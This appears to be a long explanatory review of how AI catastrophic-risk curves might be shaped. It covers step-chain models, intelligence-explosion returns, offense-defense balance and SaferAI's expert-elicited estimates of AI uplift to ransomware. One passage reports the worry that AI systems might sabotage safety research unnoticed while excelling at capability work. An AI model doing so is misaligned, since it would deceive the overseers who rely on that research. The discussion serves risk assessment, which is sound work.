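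Real steps are rarely equally hard. If four steps each succeed 90% of the time and a fifth succeeds 10% of the time, the project succeeds 6.6% of the time. Raising the four strong steps to 100% increases this only to 10%, while raising the weak one to 50% increases it to 33%. Both improvements raise the average across the five steps from 74% to 82%. Vaintrob considered measuring progress by average ability on the chosen set, but here two systems with the same average differ more than threefold in risk. Average ability therefore works as an axis only if the steps improve roughly in parallel.

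The independence assumption matters just as much. Two steps that each succeed half the time both succeed 25% of the time if they are independent, 50% if they always succeed together, and never if success at one rules out the other. Steps plausibly tend to succeed or fail together when one AI system carries out all of them, or when a careless target has left everything badly defended. If five steps always succeed or fail together, the whole project's chance of success is *p*, and the accelerating curve becomes a straight line. Dependence can also work against the attacker, for instance when a noisy first step alerts the defenders.

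Engineers handle this with event trees, which start from an initial event and branch at each later success or failure. The probability on each branch depends on how the earlier steps went, so multiplying along the branches gives the right answer even when the steps are related. Multiplying success rates measured separately would be a mistake in that case. Jackson and colleagues observe that some simpler models of cyber risk treat their variables as independent or nearly so. They contrast these with Bayesian networks, diagrams that record which probabilities depend on which other events. These networks require specialists to estimate many more numbers.

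Researchers can measure how strongly steps depend on each other by having an AI system attempt a whole project many times and recording the result of each step. If a project has five steps that each succeed 60% of the time, and the whole project succeeds much more often than 8% of the time, then success on one step makes success on others more likely, and the curve is straighter than the simple formula implies.

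Some projects have no natural division into steps. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) draws on a model by Toby Ord of Oxford University in which an AI system has the same chance of failing in each hour of work, counted in the time a person would take. If *h* is the system's 50% time horizon, it completes a project of length *T* with probability (1/2)^(*T*/*h*). The table compares this formula with METR's S-shaped one (with slope β = 1) for a harmful project that would take a person 40 hours.

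| Time horizon | Constant chance of failure | METR's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 20 hours | 25% | 33% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 80 hours | 71% | 67% |
| 160 hours | 84% | 80% |

The two formulas agree closely once a system's horizon matches the length of the project, but they differ more than threefold when the horizon is 10 hours. Tests on tasks several times longer than a system's horizon would show which formula is more accurate. Evaluators have the least reason to run these tests, because the system fails most of the tasks.

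### Missing complements

Denkenberger's doubt about relying on coding alone gives a reason to expect a long flat stretch. If superhuman coding is very dangerous only when combined with planning and deception, the three abilities are complements, meaning that each adds little without the others. A graph of risk against coding ability then stays low, however good the coding gets, until AI can also plan and deceive. At that point risk rises sharply, perhaps with no change in coding.

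Economists describe how far one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0 nothing can replace a missing input, and higher values mean that plenty of one can partly make up for a shortage of another. Tadepalli applies the idea to AI research. Suppose AI systems can do a share α of the tasks, with unlimited computing power to do them, while a fixed number of people do the rest. For σ between 0 and 1, research output can then be at most

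(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the people could produce alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is a tenfold increase at σ = 0. At σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, it is about 370-fold. The range he considers plausible runs from 0 to 0.83, so the same missing tenth of the work could hold research back severely or hardly at all.

A person can supply the complementary abilities that an AI system lacks. A criminal, for example, can do the planning and lying and use the system only to write code. Denkenberger's flat curve therefore fits an AI system acting alone better than it fits deliberate misuse. Even for a system acting alone, the flat stretch will be short if planning and deception improve alongside coding. Abilities in general-purpose models have tended to improve together.

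A missing complement is easy to confuse with a long chain, because both keep risk close to zero at first. A project with five independent steps, each with a 20% chance of success, succeeds about 0.03% of the time. So does a project with four steps at 90% and one at 0.05%. Improving all five steps in the first project to 30% raises its chance to only 0.24%, but one breakthrough that brings the weak step in the second to 50% raises its chance to 33%. Someone who recorded only completed projects would not see this difference in time for it to be useful.

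Scoring each step separately would reveal the difference, and so would an experiment in which a skilled person supplies the ability the AI system seems to lack. If adding a good human planner makes a strong coding system far more effective, but improving its coding without a planner does not, planning is the missing complement.

Denkenberger was answering an argument he attributed to the book *Life 3.0*, that superhuman AI coding alone would be extremely risky because a system could use it to improve itself. On that view, coding can produce its own complements, so the disagreement is about whether AI research can be self-reinforcing.

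### When AI speeds up AI research

A common model of research starts from three assumptions. More research effort *R* produces faster progress. Some of the extra effort duplicates other work. And ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If *A* is the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research work that a given amount of computing can do, then

d*A*/d*t* = *k* *R*^λ *A*^(1−β)

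Here λ is at most 1 and is lower when there is more duplication, while β is higher when ideas get harder to find more quickly. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling efficiency doubles the research effort. *R* is then proportional to *A*, and the growth rate (d*A*/d*t*)/*A* is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1.

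Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use *r* for the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles once. The table shows how much *r* matters if there is no duplication (λ = 1).

| Returns *r* | Length of the eleventh doubling compared with the first |
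|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.7 times as long |
| 1.0 | the same |
| 1.2 | about a third |
| 1.9 | about a twenty-seventh |

Chan and colleagues cite 2025 work by Ho and Whitfill that puts *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

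Tadepalli collects other, less extreme estimates, including 1.89 for language models, 1.26 and 1.2 for computer vision, and 0.83 for computer chess. Only the language-model estimate has an interval wholly above 1, from 1.07 to 3.21. These figures also describe research by people, so applying them to research by AI means assuming that they carry over.

Tadepalli's own model adds a second condition, which links the feedback argument to missing complements. Efficiency has to improve fast enough, and so does capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do. The tasks left to people limit overall progress if capability improves too slowly, and if efficiency does, each task gets less of a fixed supply of computing as AI takes on more of them. The returns to both have to exceed 1, and recent trends put them at 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability.

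The efficiency figure is the yearly growth in efficiency, 0.92 on a logarithmic scale, divided by the growth in research staff, 0.86. Both growth rates are uncertain, and one estimate of the part of efficiency growth that does not depend on the scale of training is only 0.09. When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Both conditions held in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth.

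Both papers allow that obstacles could flatten the curve. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers use to run experiments. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data available suggest software alone could not cause an explosion if the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the size of the largest training runs. They do not know whether it does. But Tadepalli's model also leaves out AI systems far better than people at choosing research directions, which could make progress faster than he estimates.

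When *r* is greater than 1, the equation above makes *A* infinite at a finite date, so its graph against time ends in a vertical line. Nobody expects *A* to become literally infinite, but Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that even the tendency towards infinity comes partly from treating improvement as continuous. Real AI systems improve in rounds, because someone has to design, train and deploy one system before it can help with the next.

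If a system starts at *A* = 1 and improves continuously at the rate *A*², *A* becomes infinite after one unit of time. If improvement instead comes in rounds that each take one unit and add *A*² only when they finish, *A* has reached only 2 by then. Further rounds take it to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, so it grows very fast but always stays finite. Ord proves that growth in rounds can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds' length shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, though developers can also improve a model after its main training.

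Ord's result rules out a vertical line but not a sharp bend. Growth from 1 to 3.3 million in five rounds would overwhelm most institutions if each round took three months. But the length of a round now matters as much as *r*, and most of the recent economic models leave out round length.

How this affects a risk curve depends on what the vertical axis shows. If it shows yearly risk at a fixed level of ability, faster research makes no difference. If it shows risk over the year after systems first reach a level, the curve bends where the feedback begins, because abilities grow only a little in a year that starts just below that point but may outgrow everyone's preparations in a year that starts just above it.

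The clearest evidence for such a bend would be progress that kept accelerating while research staff and computing stayed level, but no leading company is likely to run that experiment. The next best evidence is how fast efficiency grows compared with research effort, and how much time passes between successive generations of models. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems, because outsiders cannot estimate *r* properly without that breakdown.

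### Attack and defence

So far every curve has risen or stayed flat. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give a reason one might rise and then fall. They ask what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more.

In their model of hacking, a computer system contains *N* undiscovered vulnerabilities. The attacker's effort turns up *A* of them at random. The defender separately finds and repairs *D*. On average the defender has therefore already found a fraction *D*/*N* of the attacker's discoveries, which leaves

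usable vulnerabilities = *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

as long as neither side has found all of them. With ten vulnerabilities and equal effort, the attacker is left with 1.6 when each side finds two, 2.5 when each finds five, 1.6 when each finds eight, and none when each finds all ten. At first the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so extra effort mostly helps the attacker. Later the defender has found nearly everything. A similar model of ground invasions gives the same pattern, since a small army leaves gaps in its line and a large one can fill them.

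If better AI tools act like extra effort by both attackers and defenders, risk rises and then falls as AI improves at finding vulnerabilities. Risk falls only if defences improve too. If the defender stays at two discoveries while the attacker goes from none to ten, usable vulnerabilities rise in a straight line from zero to eight.

Unequal effort changes the peak. If the defender finds only one vulnerability for every five that the attacker finds, the attacker reaches eight usable ones before the number starts to fall. The model also covers only a single round of conflict, in which nobody introduces new vulnerabilities. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence would win in the long run if defenders could find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appeared. After a flaw is found, somebody still has to repair it and users have to install the repair. If AI speeds up discovery much more than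 repair, the decline could come late or never. If both sides use similar tools, they will more often find the same flaws, which favours the defender.

Measuring how often attackers and defenders find the same vulnerabilities would also locate the peak. A small overlap suggests more effort still helps attackers, and a large one suggests the peak has passed. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite evidence, which they call inconclusive, that rediscovery was uncommon before 2019. Deaths in war would be a much worse guide. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* points out that they do not measure the balance between attack and defence, and they also depend on how often people choose to fight.

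Defenders don't get a chance to catch up with every kind of harm. Chan and colleagues expect AI to speed up attack and defence at similar rates in largely digital areas such as hacking. They point out that in biology, a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. A hump-shaped risk curve for cyber attacks is therefore weak evidence that the curve for pandemics has the same shape.

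### Wealth, safety and the tightrope

A broader argument for a curve that falls comes from economics. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider catastrophes that would end human civilization. In their main model, society can use technology at level *A* to consume as much as possible, or give up some consumption for safety. If it keeps a fraction *x* of what it could consume, the yearly chance of catastrophe is proportional to

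*A*^α × *x*^β, with β greater than α

In their example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and society consumes all the gain, risk doubles. If society keeps consumption at the old level and spends the rest on safety, *x* and the risk both fall by half. They argue that a poor society rationally accepts new dangers because it badly needs the extra consumption. As it gets richer, it gains less from each extra purchase and has more to lose, so it eventually spends enough on safety for risk to fall. The total risk over all time stays below 100% only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough as people get richer.

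Their simulation puts today's risk at 0.1% a year, with a peak about 25 years away and a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. They chose the parameters partly to make the graph clear, so the date of the peak is an illustration. More surprisingly, a sudden ten-year leap forward in technology raises the chance of survival in the simulation by about 0.7 percentage points. If each level of technology carries its own yearly risk, moving faster means spending fewer years at the dangerous levels.

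The argument could fail in several ways. The model has a single planner who weighs danger against consumption, but a commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that countries may build dangerous technology out of fear of being conquered, however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people usually assert, without much defence, that the period of danger is temporary. They also concede that the result on speed can fail if danger comes from inventing things rather than from having them, since a faster society then makes the same risky inventions sooner. In an early version written alone, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if growth increases risk strongly and research quickly gets less productive.

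Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model assumes that all technologies speed up together, and this assumption matters most for a narrow set of capabilities. They also give an example in which protective measures improve on a fixed timetable while the dangerous technology speeds up, and the acceleration turns a survivable future into certain catastrophe. Rapid progress in AI research or hacking, while vaccines and institutions develop at their old pace, looks more like this example than like the balanced growth in the main model.

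In the abstract of the 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the more limited claim that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may well be high, and that below that rate growth poses no trade-off between consumption and safety. Evidence that richer societies give up a growing share of consumption for safety, even while competing with each other, would support the wealth argument. If the share stayed level as AI improved, we would have little reason to expect this mechanism to reduce risk.

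Ben Garfinkel, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, drew a similar hump without a mathematical model in *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, an undated set of slides. He describes a "tightrope scenario" in which the risk of catastrophe rises and then, if people avoid disaster for long enough, falls back towards zero. He says risk could fall if people learn to recognize and build safe systems, if they develop better defences, or if governments restrict dangerous development. He wants to "compress the curve" by lowering its peak and bringing risk down sooner.

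Garfinkel contrasts the tightrope with worlds where humanity is either safe or doomed whatever it does. He recommends planning for the tightrope, even if it is not very likely, because effort makes a difference there. That is a sensible way to choose what to work on, but it is not evidence that the real curve falls. His curve also plots risk against time rather than capability. An AI system of a given ability might become less dangerous each year as protections improve, even though a more capable system would be more dangerous in any one year.

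Evaluators can tell these apart by assessing old and new systems against the same defences, then reassessing one old system as defences change. If an unchanged system becomes less dangerous each year, the defences are working. If newer systems are still more dangerous than older ones under identical conditions, risk is still rising with capability.

### Abilities that lower risk

The models of attack and defence treat safety as something people buy or build with AI's help. Vaintrob's footnote about narrow superhuman tools suggests the stronger possibility that progress on some abilities directly lowers the risk from more general systems. In Kaplan and Garrick's shorthand, risk = hazard / safeguards, so progress on an ability lowers risk if it increases safeguards by a larger percentage than it increases the hazard. An ability that adds 20% to the hazard and 50% to safeguards cuts risk by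 a fifth, while one that adds 50% to each leaves risk unchanged.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up work on still more capable AI. In the other, people use AI safely to get better at making AI safe, judging its risks, and holding back development when necessary. For example, AI could prove that important software is free of certain flaws, watch other AI systems for bad behaviour, or help develop cheap tests for new diseases. Carlsmith hopes the safety loop will outpace or restrain the capability loop.

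Carlsmith uses "sweet spot" to mean a range of ability in which AI systems can improve safety enormously but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the precautions in place. If such a range exists and people use it well, a risk curve could dip there before rising again. He thinks this range is a particularly good place to slow down, because each extra month allows more safety work than a month of delay with weaker systems would. He does not claim that the range certainly exists or would last long, and he notes that better precautions would widen it.

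The main difficulty is that most of the abilities that could reduce risk could also increase it. A system that can automate safety research can probably automate capabilities research too, and a tool that finds software flaws for defenders also finds them for attackers. The effect on risk depends less on the ability than on who uses it and for what. A narrower tool, such as one that only checks proofs about software, is more likely to lower risk by itself.

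Carlsmith takes seriously the worry that AI systems might do capability work well but sabotage safety work, or that people might be unable to tell good safety research from bad. Some researchers go further and think AI labour will be too unsafe or too unhelpful until people have made radical progress on alignment on their own. If they are right, the risk curve has no dip. Carlsmith thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI's help before seriously trying to use it.

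An AI company could test for the dip by giving the same system comparable projects in safety and capability research and measuring how much it speeds up each. A larger speed-up for safety would be encouraging only if people could check the results, since unnoticed sabotage would look like fast progress. Trials would therefore be more informative if they used safety problems whose answers the evaluators already know but the AI system has no access to.

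## Expert judgement tied to benchmark tasks

Simple models can rule out some shapes for a risk curve, but they don't determine its height. SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, has tried to estimate both shape and height by asking cybersecurity specialists how much an attacker would gain from AI that can do every benchmark task up to a given difficulty.

### One step of one attack

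Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot in March 2025, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. In their scenario, a criminal gang sends deceptive emails to staff at a large company, plants malware on its systems, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. Specialists estimated only the chance that the gang would create and plant the malware, assuming that the emails had worked and that the gang had full use of the AI model. Professional forecasters had already put this chance at 25% for a gang without AI.

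The pilot used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which contestants break into a deliberately weakened program to find hidden text. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle. AI systems rarely solve a slow puzzle without also solving the quicker ones, so these times can be used to rank the puzzles by difficulty. The researchers picked five puzzles, with times from 7 to 330 minutes, and allowed 15 minutes for each. Participants read the material and made an estimate alone, then discussed it in one of two groups and revised it.

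Seven specialists answered every question, but the researchers excluded two for misreading what was asked. The full curve is therefore based on the answers of five people, three in group A and two in group B. The table gives the averages of their final estimates.

| Puzzle | Fastest human time | Group A | Group B | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
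| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the AI models of the time raised the gang's chance from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to saturate Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. Individual estimates for the hardest puzzle ranged from 38% to 75%.

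The shape of the curve depends on whether solving time is plotted on a linear or a logarithmic axis. The average rises by nine points between the first two puzzles, whose solving times are 35 minutes apart, and by ten points between the last two, which are 86 minutes apart, so the curve is steeper at the start on a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis it is much steeper at the end, because solving time increases sixfold between the first two puzzles and by only about a third between the last two.

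### Why the two groups disagreed

On the fourth puzzle, the members of group A gave final estimates of 60%, 55% and 60%, while both members of group B gave 33%. The average was 48%, which nobody proposed. Group A expected about 33 percentage points of uplift over the 25% baseline, and group B expected 8.

Group A reasoned that many gangs have limited technical skill, so a model that solves complex puzzles would help them a great deal. The group also thought the harder puzzles were close to real malware development. Group B argued that a real attack involves many connected problems, while each puzzle is an isolated one. The group added that few people know how to get good results from a language model, and one member wrote that "building LLM tools is still hard".

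Discussion widened the gap between the group averages on the fourth puzzle from 18 points to 25, while the estimates within each group moved closer together. Before talking, group A's members had answered 55%, 40% and 60%, and group B's had answered 35% and 32%. People in each group heard only one side of the argument, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right. Counting the five estimates as independent opinions would make the average look more reliable than it is. Discussion did help with misunderstandings, though. One participant, who later had to leave, cut their estimate for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30% after hearing from the others.

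The question specified what the AI system could do, so the groups' disagreement was about what solving a puzzle implies for a real attack. Murray and colleagues call this the "inference gap" and conclude that building more capture-the-flag puzzles would not close it. They recommend measuring real attack steps more directly, combining tests that have different weaknesses, and studying why experts disagree about whether a test is a good proxy.

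Some of the disagreement may have come from the wording. Participants asked how well defended the company was, how much time the gang had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. The order of the puzzles may also have pushed the estimates up, since some participants felt they should raise their answer each time. One specialist instead lowered their estimate from 45% to 40% between the second and third puzzles, because they found the third more tedious than difficult. Ranking puzzles by how long humans take to solve them is therefore an imperfect guide to how useful a model that solves them would be to an attacker.

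### From one step to nine attacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues extended the method to whole attacks. They classified attacks by who carries them out, who suffers them and how they work, then selected nine combinations. To classify the attackers, they used a scale from the research institute RAND that runs from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the most important operations of the most capable states).

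| Attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| OC1: an amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing emails that lead to redirected invoices |
| OC2: one to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft using bought passwords; phishing to steal passwords and sell them |
| OC3: about ten professionals with up to $1 million | Flooding a company's servers with traffic; ransomware against a small firm; ransomware against a large firm |
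| OC4: a leading state hacking unit | Sabotage of a regional electricity company; sabotage of a very large one |
| OC5: a top-priority state unit | Stealing designs from a weapons manufacturer |

They broke each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 objectives, such as getting into a network, gaining administrator privileges and moving from one machine to another. They kept a step only if failing at it would ruin the whole attack. They also left out steps, such as evading detection, whose effects other steps already covered, to avoid counting the same difficulty twice. They had considered modelling a typical company network in detail instead, but there is little data on particular networks, and specialists would have had to estimate far too many numbers.

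An attack in the model succeeds only if every step succeeds, so its overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities of each step. The researchers asked specialists to estimate each step's probability assuming the previous step had succeeded, which partly accounts for dependence between steps. They then put the overall probability into the four-factor formula for expected yearly harm.

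To link these factors to AI ability, Murray and colleagues looked at about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks. They rejected most of them for using multiple-choice questions or relying on a language model to grade answers. They kept Cybench and BountyBench, a collection of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They tied each factor to one benchmark, generally Cybench for steps that involve cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench for steps that involve exploiting flaws in working systems. Neither benchmark tests persuasion or negotiation, so for those steps the specialists had to extrapolate from programming skill.

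BountyBench has no human solving times, so the researchers had a language model rank the tasks by difficulty in four ways, combined the rankings, and asked a specialist to check part of the result. To place an actual AI system on this scale, they took the five tasks that an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model had solved, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, and added up the ranks to get 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113, so they placed the agent at the 14th task.

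The model then treats the agent as able to do the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, but the agent had failed at 12 of those 14 and solved three tasks ranked far above them. Two systems at the same point on this axis could therefore have very different skills, which weakens the claim that a narrow benchmark score captures what matters about risk. The ranking may also be wrong, since if it were a good guide to difficulty for AI, the agent's failures should cluster among the hard tasks. The researchers note that the published results did not cover newer models, so this placement probably understates what AI could do in late 2025.

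### The ransomware baseline in numbers

The specialists worked through only one of the nine scenarios, in which a gang of about ten people attacks a small or medium-sized firm. The gang exploits a flaw in one of the firm's internet-facing systems, steals the firm's data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. Murray and colleagues built the baseline from security companies' reports, government statistics and court cases.

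| Factor, without AI | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs making this kind of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator privileges | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Moving between machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Encrypting files and disrupting work | 60% | 80% | 90% |
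| Ransom per successful attack, counting non-payers | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.3 million | $0.65 million | $1.5 million |

Four further steps, such as collecting the data and sending it out, have most likely values of 85% or 90%. With those included, the chance that an attack succeeds is about 6.4%. Multiplying all the most likely values gives

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $815,000 ≈ $104 million a year

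This is about 0.02% of the $500 billion that Anterola and colleagues use as the yearly baseline for all cybercrime. The scenario is so small because each detail that makes it easier to estimate also excludes other attacks. The nine scenarios together still cover only part of cybercrime, so adding up their curves would not give a curve for all of it.

The baseline is uncertain even before AI is considered. The researchers arrived at ten gangs by starting from a rough count of 700 ransomware affiliates (criminals who carry out attacks using software supplied by a larger outfit). They assumed that 200 of these were teams of about ten, that 40% of the teams attacked firms of the right size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through a software flaw. Three calculations of the number of attempts gave 150, 350 and 400 a year. They settled on 200 because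 they put most weight on the lowest figure, which was based on how much work ten people can do.

The annual total would be about $29,000 if every factor took its low value and about $16 billion if every factor took its high value. Either outcome is very unlikely because it would require thirteen extreme values at once, so the plausible range is much narrower. Estimating it requires some way to combine the uncertainties.

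### Collecting and combining the estimates

SaferAI used the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Specialists first make their own estimates, then discuss their reasons to clear up misunderstandings rather than to reach a consensus, and finally estimate again in private. Each estimate includes a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the specialist's confidence that the truth lies between them. People tend to make their ranges too narrow when asked for a fixed level of confidence, such as 90%, and choosing their own level seems to reduce this error.

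Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability, or 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds. To save work, the researchers left out steps with a baseline chance of success of at least 85%, since AI can add little to these. The exercise still took eight weeks and cost about $10,000 for one scenario.

They turned each answer into a probability distribution. For chances of success, they used the beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and can lean either way. For quantities such as the number of gangs, they used a related distribution called PERT, defined by a minimum *a*, a most likely value *m* and a maximum *b*. Its mean is

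μ = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

A computer then drew one value from each distribution, multiplied the values to get a yearly loss, and repeated this many times. This procedure, called Monte Carlo sampling, gives a distribution of losses in which extreme results are as rare as the input distributions imply.

For each run, the computer picked one specialist at random and used that person's estimates for every factor. Keeping each person's estimates together matters because someone who expects many more gangs may also expect each attack to succeed more often. Suppose one specialist expects 10 attacks with a 10% chance of success, and another expects 100 with a 50% chance. They expect 1 and 50 successful attacks, an average of 25.5. Averaging each factor separately would give 55 attacks with a 30% chance of success, or 16.5 successful attacks.

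### What the specialists expected

The study presents its main results as multiples of the baseline. It compares the baseline with AI as of late 2025 and with a "saturated" level, at which AI can do every task in both benchmarks. The specialists expected risk to be above the baseline at the late-2025 level and highest at saturation. GPT-6 Astra has since saturated ExploitBench, another hacking benchmark, so AI may already be near the saturated level that the specialists had to imagine.

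Even the late-2025 point is approximate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve roughly half of Cybench, a level that corresponds to puzzles that took the fastest people about 45 minutes. The specialists had answered questions about only five Cybench puzzles, and the hardest one below that level had taken 11 minutes. Murray and colleagues used the estimates for that puzzle, which probably makes the uplift at this point too small.

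The specialists' reasons suggest that different factors follow curves of different shapes. Most thought that AI able to do only the easier tasks would hardly help a gang get into a network. Later tasks involve exploiting the kind of flaw that gives access, so estimates jumped there and then levelled off. For the final step of encrypting files, estimates stayed flat and then rose sharply, because the specialists thought this step needed long chains of reasoning. The overall curve is the product of these separate curves, so it can look smooth even when the estimate for one step changes suddenly.

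Some of the limits had little to do with technical skill. One large ransomware operation had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims may not pay a criminal they have never heard of. Several specialists therefore doubted that better AI would bring in many new gangs. Ransoms also depend on what a firm can afford. Where such limits apply, the curve for the number of gangs or the size of a ransom could stay fairly flat while the chance of a successful break-in rises.

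The specialists also disagreed about whether AI that is very good at hacking would be good at negotiating a ransom. Some argued that skills in older models rose together, because they all came from training on large amounts of text. Newer models get much of their technical skill from reinforcement learning, so a model could improve greatly at programming without becoming much more persuasive. If that is right, hacking benchmarks will become a worse guide to the parts of an attack that depend on people.

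### Two benchmarks and a moving bottleneck

Estimated risk rose more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. Murray and colleagues suggest that BountyBench may be more relevant to real attacks because it uses real flaws, or that its five chosen tasks may span a wider range of difficulty. They also tied different factors to different benchmarks, so BountyBench would appear to matter more if it happened to have the factors that AI can change most. Asking specialists about the same factor twice, once with each benchmark, would separate these explanations.

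SaferAI also calculated which steps hold attackers back most. Its measure gives each step a share of the attack's overall difficulty, using logarithms so that the shares add up:

share of step *t* = log *p*ₜ / log *P*(success)

Here *p*ₜ is the chance that step *t* succeeds once the earlier steps have, and *P*(success) is the chance that the whole attack succeeds. For example, an attack with four steps that each work half the time succeeds 6.25% of the time, and each step accounts for a quarter of the difficulty. Without AI, gaining administrator privileges was a larger obstacle than moving between machines, but the order reversed with AI at the late-2025 level. Getting into the network was the second-largest obstacle at both levels, but it mattered less at saturation.

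If the horizontal axis measures the ability that limits attackers today, it may tell us little about risk once AI has supplied that ability, because another step then becomes the bottleneck. Defenders could also use the shares to decide which steps to make harder. Murray and colleagues describe an alternative by Rodriguez and colleagues, who look for the steps that take at least 10% of an attack's resources and measure how far AI reduces the resources those steps need. Resource use may be the better measure for an attacker who can keep trying until a step works, while the chance of success matters more when a failed attempt would alert the target.

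### Where the uncertainty grew

The specialists' uncertainty about total damage grew as they considered more capable AI. They had some evidence of what existing systems could do, but had to imagine the effects of AI solving the hardest tasks. The distribution of possible losses at saturation had such a long upper tail that its mean was above the 75th percentile.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and more so for harder tasks. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, so estimates bunch together as they approach it, whereas quantities have no such limit, and one person can expect 20 gangs and another 200. Agreement on the probability of a step is therefore less impressive than it looks.

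Murray and colleagues checked whether specialists gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average, since people who know that most colleagues disagree have some reason to be less sure. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.80, so some participants hardly adjusted their ranges. One specialist gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline for the same factor, and another gave identical answers for all five tasks on one factor. Such answers may be mistakes, but they could also reflect a real belief that AI makes no difference, in which case removing them would bias the curve upward.

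The specialists as a group expected risk to rise with every harder task. However, they saw all the tasks together and knew which ones the researchers considered harder, which makes this result less informative. Giving each task to a separate group would show whether the risk estimates still followed the same order.

### Simulated experts

At $10,000 and eight weeks each, the other eight scenarios would have cost another $80,000 and required many more hours from a small pool of people. Murray and colleagues instead used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, including a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence. They gave the model a description of each expert, the baseline values and the benchmark task, and told it to reason through the steps before giving an estimate. A human specialist then checked the results for implausible numbers.

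In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied. If the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% lower, the total would be about 37 times smaller. The human experts did expect a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts, in places by more than a factor of ten.

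The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did. They were one model given five descriptions, so their opinions may not be independent. Their uncertainty did not grow steadily with AI ability. In some cases, they estimated less uplift from an AI system that could do a harder task, even though the instructions said it could also do all the easier ones. This may be an error, or the estimates may reflect that the harder task was less relevant to the step in question.

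The comparison shows that the choice between human and simulated experts can change the height of the curve as much as a change in the AI ability on its horizontal axis. It doesn't show which estimates are closer to the truth, because nobody knows the true values. The human experts may have exaggerated the danger.

The study's broadest result is that AI at the late-2025 level increased risk in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. That result relies on the simulated experts, who supplied the uplift estimates for at least eight of the nine. The researchers also selected only scenarios in which they expected AI to help noticeably, so seven out of nine is not an estimate of the share of all cyber attacks that AI makes worse.

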